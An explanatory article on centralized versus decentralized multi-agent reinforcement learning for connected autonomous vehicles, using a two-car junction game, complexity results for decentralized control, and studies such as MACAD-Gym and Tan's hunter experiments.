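# Centralized and Decentralized Learning for Connected Autonomous Vehicles, and What Each Assumes About Other Vehicles' Policies

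## What is learned, and what can be centralized?

Connected autonomous vehicles are self-driving vehicles that exchange data with one another, with roadside equipment or with a remote server. The data can reveal things a vehicle's own sensors miss, like a car hidden behind a building, and it lets several vehicles coordinate a merge or a crossing. Engineers have often treated this coordination as an explicit optimization problem. Hua, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control*, point out that these methods tend to need a precise model of the traffic, which is not always available, and to take too long to compute for a moving vehicle. Many researchers therefore let the vehicles learn to drive by trial and error, mostly in simulation.

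Each vehicle learns a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the vehicle observes into a driving action. When several vehicles learn at once, one central learner can collect experience from all of them and update all their policies, aiming for the best result for the group. Alternatively, each vehicle can have its own learner, which improves that vehicle's driving and treats the other vehicles as part of the surroundings. The right action at a junction depends on what the other drivers are about to do, and the two designs make very different assumptions about how much a learner knows about this.

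### Learning from reward

Both designs rest on reinforcement learning. A vehicle observes its situation, takes an action such as braking, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the outcome. Then the cycle repeats, and training adjusts the policy so that the rewards add up to more over time. Later rewards usually count for less. Donatus, Ter and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, write the quantity to maximize, the return, as

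$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away carries about 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one.

Many of the algorithms in driving research combine an actor, which is the policy, with a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. After each action, the algorithm adds the reward received to the critic's discounted estimate for the new situation, then subtracts its estimate for the old one. If the result is positive, the action turned out better than the critic estimated, and the algorithm makes that action more likely in similar situations. If it is negative, the algorithm makes the action less likely.

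The critic is used only during training. Amato (2024) similarly notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the learning algorithm needs rewards to judge policies, but a trained policy can run without them. Training can therefore use information that no car will have on the road.

### The junction as a game

The cycle just described has a single learner in it, and a junction has several. Palanisamy (2019), in *Multi-Agent Connected Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed treating connected driving as a partially observable Markov game, a reinforcement-learning version of what game theorists call a partially observable stochastic game. Suppose three cars approach a junction with a stop sign. The game then consists of:

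- **Vehicles**, numbered 1 to $n$. Here $n$ is 3.
- **States**, written $s$. A state is the complete situation at one moment, including the position and speed of every car and background conditions such as the weather.
- **Joint actions**, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, with one action per vehicle in the same time step. One car accelerates while the other two brake, for example.
- **Joint observations**, $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$. Car 1 receives only $o_1$, perhaps a camera image in which a truck blocks the view of car 3.
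- **Transitions**, the probabilities that a given joint action in a given state leads to each possible next state and set of observations.
- **Rewards**, one function $R_i$ for each vehicle, which depends on the state and on the joint action.

With one vehicle, this shrinks to the ordinary single-learner problem.

The separate reward functions matter for driving because, as Palanisamy observes, interests in traffic are often neither fully aligned nor fully opposed. If all the vehicles share one reward, the game becomes a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, the case Amato covers. Results for that case apply directly to a fleet with one common goal, but applying them to cars with private destinations requires a separate argument.

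Palanisamy models each observation as a degraded version of the true state, with the loss depending on the vehicle's sensors. Connection lets vehicles recover some of the lost information through messages from other vehicles, and in principle all of it if they share enough. These messages can reveal where a hidden car is, but not the policy that will be driving it a second later.

As a further simplification, each policy responds only to the current observation. Amato warns that such policies can do arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history of observations. For example, a policy without memory cannot account for a cyclist who was visible earlier but is now hidden behind a van.

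Each vehicle tries to maximize its own expected reward over the $T$ steps of a drive:

$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the policy of vehicle $i$, $\pi_{-i}$ is the policies of all the other vehicles, and $r_i$ is vehicle $i$'s reward at each step. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything uncertain, including what the other vehicles do. If the other vehicles start driving differently, $J_i$ changes even when $\pi_i$ stays the same. This is true even if the reward counts only the vehicle's own progress, since other vehicles can block the road. A driving policy's score therefore means little unless we know which other vehicles were on the road at the time. This dependence causes trouble for both designs. A central learner that maximizes the global objective, the sum of $J_i$ over all vehicles, has to deal with every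 policy at once. An independent learner faces non-stationarity, which means its learning problem keeps changing because the other vehicles are learning too.

The smallest useful version of the junction has two cars, A and B, that arrive together. Each chooses once whether to go or yield, without knowing the other's choice. If one goes and the other yields, the car that goes gets 3 and the car that waits gets 1. If both yield, neither moves and both get 0. If both go, they collide and each gets −10. Each cell gives A's reward first and B's second.

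| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **A yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

### Three things "centralized" can describe

The word "centralized" causes a good deal of confusion in this field, because researchers use it for three separate design choices.

One choice is whether to centralize policy updates. For connected driving, Palanisamy separates actors, which drive and gather experience, from learners, which use it to improve the policies. In the centralized version, a single learner serves all the vehicles, and Palanisamy notes that finding the best joint policy requires access to all of their policies. In the decentralized version, each vehicle has its own learner and pursues its own $J_i$. Palanisamy adds that this version extends to traffic in which people drive some of the vehicles.

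Another choice is whether the critic takes in the observations and actions of one vehicle (a decentralized critic) or of all vehicles (a centralized critic). *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026), a study of connected vehicles at an intersection, combines a centralized critic with decentralized actors, so training uses information from all the vehicles, but each vehicle drives with its own policy.

Critic updates can be decentralized even when they depend on knowledge of every agent's behavior. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) modifies MADDPG, an algorithm whose critics normally use the observations and actions of all agents, to remove the need for a central trainer. Each agent updates its own critic from its own stored experience, but that experience includes the actual actions of all the other agents.

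The remaining choice is what chooses the vehicles' actions as they drive. In *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a roadside computer combines its own sensor data with what the vehicles send, and one policy outputs an action for every connected vehicle in the area. Execution is therefore centralized, but only within that area. The cars drive themselves on the approach, hand over control when they enter, and take it back after the junction. *TSC* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains vehicles for dense traffic with centralized information, but execution is fully decentralized, with each vehicle acting on its own sensors and no communication between vehicles.

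Decentralized execution can still depend on communication. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, each vehicle chooses its own actions, but the design assumes that it receives the other vehicles' states by communication, so it needs a working link to decide well.

The usual labels bundle these choices into three packages. The table follows the definitions that Amato gives, adapted to vehicles.

| Label | Who updates the policies | What the learning algorithm can use | Who chooses actions on the road |
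|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized training and execution | A central learner | Observations, actions and rewards of all vehicles | One controller, for all vehicles |
| Centralized training with decentralized execution | Usually a central learner | The same, and sometimes the simulator's full state | Each vehicle, from its own observations |
| Decentralized training and execution | An independent learner in each vehicle | That vehicle's own observations, actions and reward | Each vehicle, from its own observations |

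Amato and Donatus and colleagues both describe the middle package as the most common in current research. It is also the vaguest. Amato notes that nobody seems to have defined it formally, and takes it to cover any use of information or coordination in training that the agents will lack during execution. Published labels are therefore unreliable. Amato gives the example of the Multi-Agent Transformer, which researchers often classify as decentralized in execution even though each agent's action depends on what the other agents observe and on what some of them have already chosen. Donatus and colleagues are also inconsistent in labeling PS-TRPO, a method in which all agents share one policy network. The text of their survey describes it as decentralized in execution, but the summary table lists it as centralized in both training and execution.

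Confusing centralized training with centralized execution can lead to wrong conclusions about risk. Hua and colleagues list a single point of failure among the drawbacks of centralized training with decentralized execution, whereas Donatus and colleagues attribute that weakness to centralized execution. The second view fits cars already on the road better. If a training server fails, learning stops, but a car that carries its finished policy on board keeps driving. If a roadside controller fails while steering six cars through a junction, all six immediately need another way to drive.

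### The MACAD-Gym experiment

Palanisamy also released MACAD-Gym, a platform for studying these questions by training several road users at once in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with realistic 3D scenes. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) describe MACAD-Gym as a useful supplement to CARLA. Palanisamy's paper later appeared at the 2020 International Joint Conference on Neural Networks, and driving researchers still cite it, recently in *COIN* (2026).

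The paper's experiment used three cars at a three-way junction with a stop sign. One had to turn left and the other two go straight. At each step, a car received a 168-by-168-pixel color image from its own camera and picked one of nine actions: accelerate, brake, coast, steer left, steer right, or accelerate or brake while steering to either side. An episode ran for at most 500 steps and ended early if there was a collision.

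Each car had its own reward. It gained one point per meter of progress toward its goal and a little for picking up speed, and it lost points for collision damage, driving onto the sidewalk and straying into the opposing lane. Palanisamy included an optional term that could encourage or discourage cooperation. Without that term, a car gained nothing from another car's progress, and other cars affected its reward only by getting in its way or hitting it.

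Palanisamy trained the cars with IMPALA, an algorithm in which many copies of the simulation feed experience to a learner. The cars learned what Palanisamy calls a "reasonably good driving policy", crossing the junction without colliding and within the time limit. The results, which Palanisamy presents as preliminary, are reward curves for the three cars together and for each one separately. They show that several policies can learn side by side from raw camera images and end up compatible with one another, but only at one junction, with fixed starting points and one weather setting, among cars that had trained together from the beginning.

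Palanisamy describes both centralized and decentralized learners but reports results for only one set of trained cars, so the published curves do not show whether a central learner would have brought the same three cars through the junction sooner or more safely. The separation between the cars is also incomplete, since the appendix describes a configuration in which their networks share the weights of a 128-unit layer just before the output. The cars did not communicate, which is odd for a paper about connected driving but reasonable for a first trial of the software.

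## What does a central learner need to know?

A central learner aims for the best total rather than the best result for any one car. For $n$ vehicles, Palanisamy defines the globally optimal joint policy as the one that maximizes the global objective:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

Here $\pi$ is the joint policy, the list of all the vehicles' policies. In the two-car junction, the total is −20 if both cars go, 0 if both yield, and 4 if one goes and the other yields. The central optimum is therefore for one car to go and the other to yield. Either car can yield, because the optimum depends only on the total, not on how it is divided between the cars.

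To see why the learner needs both policies, suppose A goes with probability $p$ and B goes with probability $q$. Weighting the four outcomes by their probabilities gives

$$J_A = 3p + q - 14pq, \qquad J_B = p + 3q - 14pq, \qquad J_A + J_B = 4p + 4q - 28pq.$$

A training step on A's policy slightly raises or lowers $p$. The total changes by $4 - 28q$ per unit increase in $p$. If B goes one time in ten ($q = 0.1$), this is 1.2, so A should go more often. If B goes three times in ten ($q = 0.3$), it is −4.4, so A should go less often. Whether raising $p$ helps therefore depends on $q$, which is set by B's policy.

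The expression $4 - 28q$ is also the sum of two changes, $3 - 14q$ in A's own reward and $1 - 14q$ in B's, and a central learner counts both. With eight cars, the learner has eight policies to adjust, and a change to any one of them can alter all eight terms of the sum, so it needs access to every policy.

### Three kinds of access

"Access" could mean at least three things here:

- **Permission to change a policy**, which in practice means overwriting the weights of its network.
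- **The ability to run it in simulation**, which means having a working copy that will produce an action in any situation, including ones that have never happened.
- **The ability to predict its actions**, which takes only a good estimate of what the vehicle will do next.

A learner may be able to predict how another vehicle will behave without being able to change its policy. For example, a manufacturer could give a competitor a sealed copy of its driving software, which the competitor could run but not alter. Nobody can copy or overwrite a human driver, but other road users predict human drivers all the time, with mixed success.

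Training uses the three at different steps. To gather experience, the learner has to run every policy, because the other cars must react to what the newly adjusted car does. Recordings of real traffic cannot fully replace this, since a recorded driver stays on the recorded path even when the car in training cuts in front. Yu and colleagues first train on recordings to teach basic driving, then continue in a simulator where the traffic responds.

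Prediction comes in when the learner estimates how good a joint action was. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps a score $Q$ for each possible action. Amato gives the version for a central learner:

$$Q(h, a) \leftarrow Q(h, a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h', a') - Q(h, a)\right]$$

In this formula, $h$ is everything the vehicles have observed and done so far, $a$ is their joint action, $h'$ is the history one step later, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The maximum is over all joint actions, so the formula assumes that every vehicle will do its part of the best joint action at the next step. A learner that controls all the vehicles can make this true. If someone else controls one of them, the assumption may fail, and the scores will then be too high.

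Permission to change is what the learner needs for the last step, when it adjusts the policies.

| | Cars in one owner's simulator | A rival manufacturer's cars | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change the policy** | Yes | Only by agreement | Only indirectly, through traffic rules |
| **Run it in simulation** | Yes | Only if the rival supplies a copy | No, only a model fitted to recorded driving |
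| **Predict its actions** | Yes, from the policy itself | From observed driving or announced intentions | Roughly, from observed driving |

In a simulator with one owner, all three kinds of access are easy because the policies are files on the same computers. Separate companies would have to negotiate access, and a manufacturer has little reason to let a competitor rewrite software for which it may be liable. Access is harder still with human drivers. Irshayyid (2024), in *Highway Merging Control Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation on merging where a lane ends, notes that their behavior varies with experience, age and cultural background, so a model fitted to one group may not suit another.

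A central learner can still work without full access if it maximizes only the total reward of its own fleet and treats all other vehicles as part of the environment. Yu and colleagues' simulations took this form, with six centrally controlled connected cars among 14 simulated human-driven ones. The best policy for the six cars depends on how the other 14 drive.

Two manufacturers can each have a perfect model of the two-car junction and still cause a collision. Each computes the optimum separately and gets 4, but the total is 4 whether A goes and B yields or B goes and A yields. If A's maker picks the first solution and B's maker picks the second, both cars go and collide, for a total of −20. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the general point that treating a game with a common reward as a single decision problem gives the right optimal value but loses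 the information about which of several optimal joint actions each agent will select. A single learner avoids the problem by choosing one joint action and giving each car its part.

### How fast the joint actions multiply

The simplest way to build a central learner is to treat all the vehicles as one agent and apply an ordinary single-agent algorithm. Each action is then a joint action, which combines one action from every vehicle. With the nine driving actions in Palanisamy's experiment, three cars have $9^3 = 729$ joint actions, eight have about 43 million, and ten have about 3.5 billion.

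The number of joint actions makes it impractical to score each one and pick the highest. At a million scores per second, choosing one move for eight cars would take 43 seconds. The scores are also hard to learn, because the learner will never try most of the combinations. *Macro-Action-Based Multi-Agent/Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) states that central learning is guaranteed in theory to converge to the global optimum, but that in practice the growth in joint actions can make learning very slow and errors in the estimated scores can trap it in a local optimum. Picking the maximum of millions of uncertain scores makes these errors worse, because it favors actions whose scores are too high.

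A network with separate outputs for each car avoids the combinatorial explosion in joint actions. It takes the whole situation as input but produces nine numbers per car, so eight cars need 72 outputs and ten need 90. If each car's action is an acceleration rather than a choice from a list, one or two numbers per car are enough.

The saving has a drawback during training, when the policy still acts partly at random to explore. Separate outputs usually mean that the policy draws each car's action independently. In the two-car example, if each car goes half the time, the average total is −3, because a quarter of the trials end in a collision. A policy that flipped one coin to decide which car goes would average 4. This drawback matters less once training has settled on fixed choices, since a network that sees both cars can output "go" for one and "yield" for the other.

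Researchers have also found ways to keep the actions coordinated without listing every combination. Amato describes two:

- **Choosing car by car.** The Multi-Agent Transformer picks one agent's action at a time and feeds each choice into the next. The number of options to consider is then the sum of the agents' action counts rather than the product. AlphaStar, the StarCraft-playing system, also picks actions in sequence to control all its units centrally. The catch is that the cars then need a central controller or a communication link as they drive.
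- **Coordination graphs.** These split the total score into parts that each involve only a few agents. If every part covers one pair of cars, eight cars need at most 28 tables of 81 scores, or 2,268 numbers in place of 43 million. The method works well when most cars have little to do with one another. It cannot represent effects that only appear when three or more cars interact, such as a queue that blocks the junction.

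### One controller for eight cars

*Centralized Cooperation for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Intersections* (Guan, Ren and colleagues, 2019) describes an early learned central controller for a junction. The simulated four-way junction had one lane in each direction and no traffic lights. Two cars approached from each side in random positions and order, one turning right and the other turning left or going straight. The cars followed fixed paths, so the controller only had to decide how fast each one moved.

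The policy's 16 inputs were the speed of each of the eight cars and its distance from the middle of its path. Ten times per second, the policy set the acceleration of every car. Its network had two hidden layers of 128 units and 16 outputs. Two outputs for each car gave the average and the spread of the acceleration to try.

The reward was a short table of points for the group:

| Event | Reward |
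|---|---|
| Collision | −50 |
| Each time step | −1 |
| A car gets through | +10 |
| All cars are through | +50 |

Guan and colleagues trained the learner with a modified form of PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. They added a simple model of how the cars move, so the learner could practice on experience generated by the model as well as by the simulator. This cut training from about 1,000 rounds to about 500. Crossing times first rose and then fell. They explain that the cars first avoided collisions by waiting or crawling, and later learned to cross quickly as well.

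Guan and colleagues compared the learned controller with a planner that plans 20 steps ahead and solves a new optimization problem at every step. Over ten episodes each, the learned controller took an average of 53.44 steps (about 5.3 seconds) to clear the junction, while the planner took 241. Only the learned controller was fast enough to make a new decision every 0.1 seconds. It needed about 0.004 seconds to compute each one, while the planner needed 1.65 seconds on average and sometimes up to 30.

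The computing-time result is convincing, though part of the gap may come from the general-purpose Python solver that ran the planner. The gain in traffic speed is harder to interpret because the two methods had different goals. The learned controller only had to avoid collisions and finish quickly, while the planner also had to keep accelerations small and stay near a target speed of 8 m/s. The experiment shows that learning can replace repeated optimization, but because both methods were central, it does not show that central learning beats separate learners.

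Guan and colleagues also had every kind of access. The eight cars had no policies of their own, there were no human drivers, and the controller received every car's speed and position directly.

### When the number of cars changes

Each of the 16 inputs in Guan and colleagues' network belongs to a particular kind of car, such as the one turning left from the south, so the network has no place for a ninth car. Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, had the same restriction with three cars, six inputs and three accelerations. Their contribution was to separate collision risk from the reward and hold the expected risk near a fixed limit as the policy learned. Both designs assume a fixed number of cars, but the number at a real junction varies.

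The simplest fix is padding, in which engineers choose a maximum number of vehicles and fill the unused places with blank values. Irshayyid describes this as the usual arrangement when both training and execution are central. Padding can't handle more cars than the maximum, and a generous maximum makes the network larger and harder to train. Irshayyid used a central controller with a fixed number of vehicles for merging platoons, but used policies that run separately in each car for traffic in which the number varied.

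Yu and colleagues kept central control but changed the network to use self-attention, which computes how much each vehicle's situation should influence the processing of every other vehicle's. A mask gives absent vehicles zero influence. During training, the number of vehicles varied at random from one up to a maximum, so training covered both light and heavy traffic. Without self-attention, training took about 500 episodes to converge instead of 250. The design improves on fixed places, but training still doesn't cover traffic with more vehicles than that maximum.

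### Credit, updates and failures

A total reward shows how well the group did, but not which car was responsible. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose seven cars drive well and the eighth brakes for no reason. If the total is still better than the critic estimated, the algorithm makes all eight actions more likely, including the pointless braking. Over many episodes these errors average out, because needless braking lowers the total on average, but more cars add more noise, so learning takes more episodes.

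Irshayyid describes an earlier project that extended central control to as many as 30 vehicles at a merge on the I-696 highway. The number of possible situations and actions grew, and the researchers also identified two problems with the reward. It arrived late, because a car's action takes a while to affect the average speed of the traffic. It was also noisy, because many vehicles responded more to nearby conditions than to anything the controller did.

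More frequent rewards shorten the delay between actions and rewards. Yu and colleagues give a bonus of 100 only when every connected car reaches its destination, but they also reward progress along the way. They still add all the cars' progress into one sum, so the learner has to infer each car's contribution. Some methods use a centralized critic to separate the contributions.

Changing one policy after training can also make the others perform badly, because the policies in a joint optimum depend on one another. In the two-car example, suppose A has learned to go and B to yield, and then B's owner installs new software that always goes. The total falls from 4 to −20, the worst possible result, even though A has not changed. Retraining A to yield would bring the total back to 4. A real fleet would rarely update all at once. With just two software versions in circulation, eight cars can meet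 in 256 different combinations, and training only on matching versions covers two of them.

Central execution also makes cars depend on a single server, as described earlier. Yu and colleagues' design partly addresses this by giving the roadside unit control only within 25 meters and keeping the car's own driving software in charge until the link is working and the handover is complete. This protects a car that never connects, but not one that loses its connection halfway across.

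### Why full knowledge is not enough

Suppose one company owns every car, can copy and change every policy, and has a perfect model of the traffic. If each car must drive using only its own observations, the company still has to find the best set of local policies, one for each car. Because the company cares only about the total reward, it can treat the sum of the cars' rewards as one shared reward. The problem is then a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, the common-reward case from the previous section.

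Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2000, proved how hard this is. They considered a planner with a complete description of the problem, including all the probabilities and rewards, and a limited number of time steps. The planner has to determine whether any joint policy achieves at least a given total. The difficulty depends on what the decision-makers can see:

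| Situation | Complexity | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the full state | P-complete | Solvable in time that grows as a power of the problem's size |
| One agent with a partial view | PSPACE-complete | Exact methods take exponential time in the worst case |
| Two or more agents, each with its own partial view | NEXP-complete | No polynomial-time method exists, and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time |

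NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer could check a guessed solution in exponential time. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. The last row is stronger than the usual claim that a problem seems hard, because Bernstein and colleagues ruled out any polynomial-time method.

Their proof takes a puzzle known to be hard, covering a square grid with tiles so that all neighboring tiles match, and turns it into a problem for two agents. Each agent sees one randomly chosen position on the grid and names a tile for it without knowing the other's position or tile. The agents lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct tiling, for example if they are adjacent but do not match. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if their policies together describe a correct tiling of the whole grid.

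A short game can have a very large grid. Chance reveals the positions one binary digit at a time, so a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares takes only 40 steps to set up, but the policies have to cover more than a million squares. A single controller that saw both positions would only need to choose two tiles that fit each other, but separate agents must each prepare an answer for every position, and each answer has to fit the other agent's answer for any position that agent might see.

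A controller that receives every car's observations can summarize them as one set of probabilities for where everything is and use it to choose the best joint action. Cars that each act on their own view have no such shared summary. When car A sees a gap, whether it should go depends on what car B would do for each thing B might have seen at that moment, and B's best choices depend on A's in the same way.

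The number of joint policies grows quickly even in tiny problems. If two cars can each go or yield, and each observes only "clear" or "blocked" after each step, Amato's formula gives each car 128 possible policies over three steps, so there are 16,384 pairs to compare. Over five steps, there are about 4.6 quintillion pairs.

The problem is just as hard when the cars can together see everything, even though no single car can. Bernstein and colleagues proved this for three or more agents in their original paper and left the two-agent case open. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues then proved it for two agents in a later paper of the same title. Sharing observations does help. As Amato explains, if all agents share all their observations at every step, standard methods for a single agent with a partial view apply again. However, the number of joint actions still multiplies with each added car, and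 the cars then rely on their communication link.

A planner can also rewrite the decentralized problem exactly as a single-agent one, without the vehicles sharing information on the road. It works with a probability distribution over the hidden state and everything the agents might have observed. Garrido-Merchán points out that updating this distribution requires the probabilities that govern the traffic and the sensors. The method therefore works for planning with a known model but does not carry over directly to a learner that has only experience.

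These are worst-case results, and some special cases are much easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identify classes of problems that range in complexity from NEXP to P, and give two algorithms that solve useful goal-oriented problems in polynomial time. They look in particular at agents whose movements and observations do not affect one another. Delivery vans on separate routes might come close to this, but cars at a junction do not, since each one can block another's path or view.

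Amato notes that finding the exact optimum is infeasible for most real problems. A central learner therefore searches for a good joint policy, usually with no way to measure how far that policy is from the best one.

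## What does a vehicle that learns alone assume about the others?

Other vehicles affect an independent learner's rewards, so it treats them as a source of randomness in its surroundings, like rain or a slippery road. It does not need to change, copy or even identify their policies.

### Averaging over the other cars

At a junction, the next state depends on what every car does. Let $T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$ be the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when vehicle $i$ takes action $a_i$ and the others take actions $a_{-i}$. If the others' policies pick those actions with probabilities $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$, then averaging over them gives

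$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The averaged $P_i$ depends only on the state and on vehicle $i$'s own action, and the rewards average in the same way. If a car on the cross street pulls out one time in five, then vehicle $i$ has a 0.2 probability of a collision when it pulls out. A patch of ice could produce the same probability.

The learner never computes this sum, since it knows neither $T$ nor $\pi_{-i}$. It simply drives, and the frequencies in its experience approach the average. Independent Q-learning therefore looks like the central version with everyone else removed:

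$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,Q_i(h_i, a_i) + \alpha\Bigl(r_i + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(h_i', b)\Bigr)$$

Here $h_i$ is vehicle $i$'s own history of observations and actions, and $b$ is any action it could take next. The new score is a weighted average of the old score and the latest estimate, which is the central formula's correction written another way. The maximum is over vehicle $i$'s actions only, so the number of actions to compare does not grow with the number of cars at the junction.

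A vehicle that learns alone implicitly assumes that the other vehicles' policies, $\pi_{-i}$, stay fixed. If those policies change, the probabilities $P_i$ change too, and the vehicle's past experience describes traffic that no longer exists. If they stay fixed, the vehicle faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, note that single-agent algorithms are then sufficient. Q-learning, for example, provably converges to the correct scores if it keeps trying every action in every state and the size of its corrections shrinks at a suitable rate.

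The solution to this single-agent problem is a best response, the policy that earns the vehicle most against the policies the others actually have:

$$\pi_i^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_i} J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

A vehicle that learns alone takes the other vehicles' policies as given, so its best policy can change when theirs do. The central optimum was instead a maximum over all the vehicles' policies at once.

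At the two-car junction, a small change in A's policy can reverse B's best response. Suppose A goes with probability $p$. Going gives B −10 if A also goes and 3 if A yields, an average of $3 - 13p$. Yielding gives B 1 if A goes and 0 otherwise, an average of $p$. The two averages are equal at $p = 3/14$, or about 0.21. B should always go if A goes less often than that, and always yield if A goes more often.

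A fixed policy can still be random, and it can react to what the learning car does. It causes trouble if it reacts to something the learner cannot observe. For example, a driver who was cut off ten seconds ago may refuse to leave a gap now, and a learner that doesn't know this will see the same situation turn out differently for no visible reason. This violates the Markov property, which holds when the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, regardless of the past. Palanisamy assumes that the driving world as a whole has this property, but not the part of it that any one car sees.

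### When the other cars learn too

If the other cars are also learning, every update to their policies changes $P_i$. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this a moving target. As each learner adjusts to the others, it changes the problem they are adjusting to.

When other vehicles change their policies, a vehicle's stored experience can mislead it. Many algorithms keep a large memory of past driving and train on random samples from it, which makes learning steadier and gets more use out of each drive. Suppose B's memory contains a thousand crossings from a period when A went one time in ten. Going earned B 1.7 on average then, and yielding earned 0.1. If A has since learned to go half the time, going now loses B 3.5 per crossing on average, while yielding earns 0.5. Replaying the old crossings still pushes B toward going, which is now the wrong action. Liang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in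 *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Opponent Modeling for Distributed Multi-agent Cooperation*, write that changing policies make this kind of replay nearly impossible. Discarding the memory avoids the problem, but the learner then needs far more new driving.

The convergence guarantees no longer hold either, because their proofs rely on the Markov property. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* gives formal conditions under which other learners break that property from one agent's point of view. In *A Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Coordination Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Nakka, Chalaki and Malikopoulos (2021) raise the same objection for cars merging onto a highway. They add that the changing policies degrade the estimates a learner uses to decide which way to adjust its own policy. They therefore give each car's critic the other cars'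 observations and actions during training, so the cars no longer learn fully separately.

Learning can still succeed without a guarantee, and separate learners sometimes reach the same result that a central learner would have reached.

### Two learners at one junction

An equilibrium is a joint policy in which each car's policy is a best response to the other's. The two-car junction has three equilibria. In two of them, one car always goes and the other always yields. In the third, each car goes with probability 3/14, and going and yielding then give it the same expected payoff.

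This third equilibrium is the only one that treats the cars alike, but each car earns only 3/14, or about 0.21, for a total of 0.43 rather than 4. Both cars yield in about 62 percent of crossings, and they collide in nearly 5 percent.

Two separate learners are unlikely to stay there. Let B go with probability $q$. The slope of A's expected reward in $p$ is $3 - 14q$, and the slope of B's in $q$ is $3 - 14p$. Suppose that A starts by chance at $p = 0.22$ and B at $q = 0.21$, and that each learner changes its own probability by one hundredth of its slope at every step. B goes slightly less than 3/14 of the time, so A's learner raises $p$ to 0.2206. A goes slightly more than 3/14 of the time, so B's learner lowers $q$ to 0.2092. The gap between $p$ and $q$ has grown by 14 percent, and it grows by another 14 percent at each further step. After about 29 steps B never goes, and after about 48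 steps A always goes.

The pair now earns 4, the same total that a central learner would find. A goes first only because of the starting values. If they had been swapped, A would have yielded and earned 1 point instead of 3. In real training, the initial network weights and random exploration determine which car goes first. Two learners that start at exactly the same value and receive exactly average rewards would settle at 3/14, but any noise breaks the tie.

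The size of the learning steps also matters. Suppose both cars start by yielding, and both learners jump straight to their best responses at the same time. Both cars then go and crash, so both learners switch back to yielding. The cars alternate between standing still and colliding for as long as training continues. If the learners take turns instead, A's learner switches to going, B's learner keeps yielding, and neither has a reason to change again.

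The two cars end up with a convention that works between them. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports a case study in which agents that adapted to one another learned such conventions, which failed with partners that did not adapt. When the task required it, the same models learned policies based on what they observed, so the paper attributes the problem to the design of the test tasks rather than to the models.

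### From Tan's hunters to current theory

The standard early comparison of independent and cooperating learners is *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993), which used a simulated hunt. Hunters on a grid chased prey that moved at random. Each hunter learned by Q-learning and could see prey only within a limited distance. When one hunter could make a catch alone, hunters that shared their experience or their policies learned faster than independent hunters, but the independent hunters eventually did as well.

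Tan then changed the rules so that catching prey required two hunters, each on the same square as the prey or next to it. With two prey on the grid, each independent hunter learned to head straight for one. If both chose the same prey, they caught it, and if not, they both lost points. Their performance kept fluctuating during training. Tan thought this was because the hunters "ignore each other". A hunter could not tell whether its partner was beside it or on the far side of the grid.

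Hunters that were also given their partner's position learned more slowly at first, because they had many more situations to learn about, but they soon overtook the independent hunters. Those that shared their sightings of prey as well did better still. In an easier version of the hunt, however, sharing sightings between very short-sighted hunters made training worse.

Tan's hunters still learned separately after this change, so missing information had caused at least part of their trouble. Connected cars can supply that information by sending each other their positions. But the partner's policy still changes, and theorists have since found that this problem is hard to remove in general.

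In *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) studied learners with low regret, meaning that each earns nearly as much as it would have with the best alternative policy in hindsight. They showed how to use such learners to find an approximate equilibrium of a one-shot game. Nobody knows a fast general method for that problem, and complexity theorists doubt one exists. If they are right, no fast method of independent learning can keep regret low in every game.

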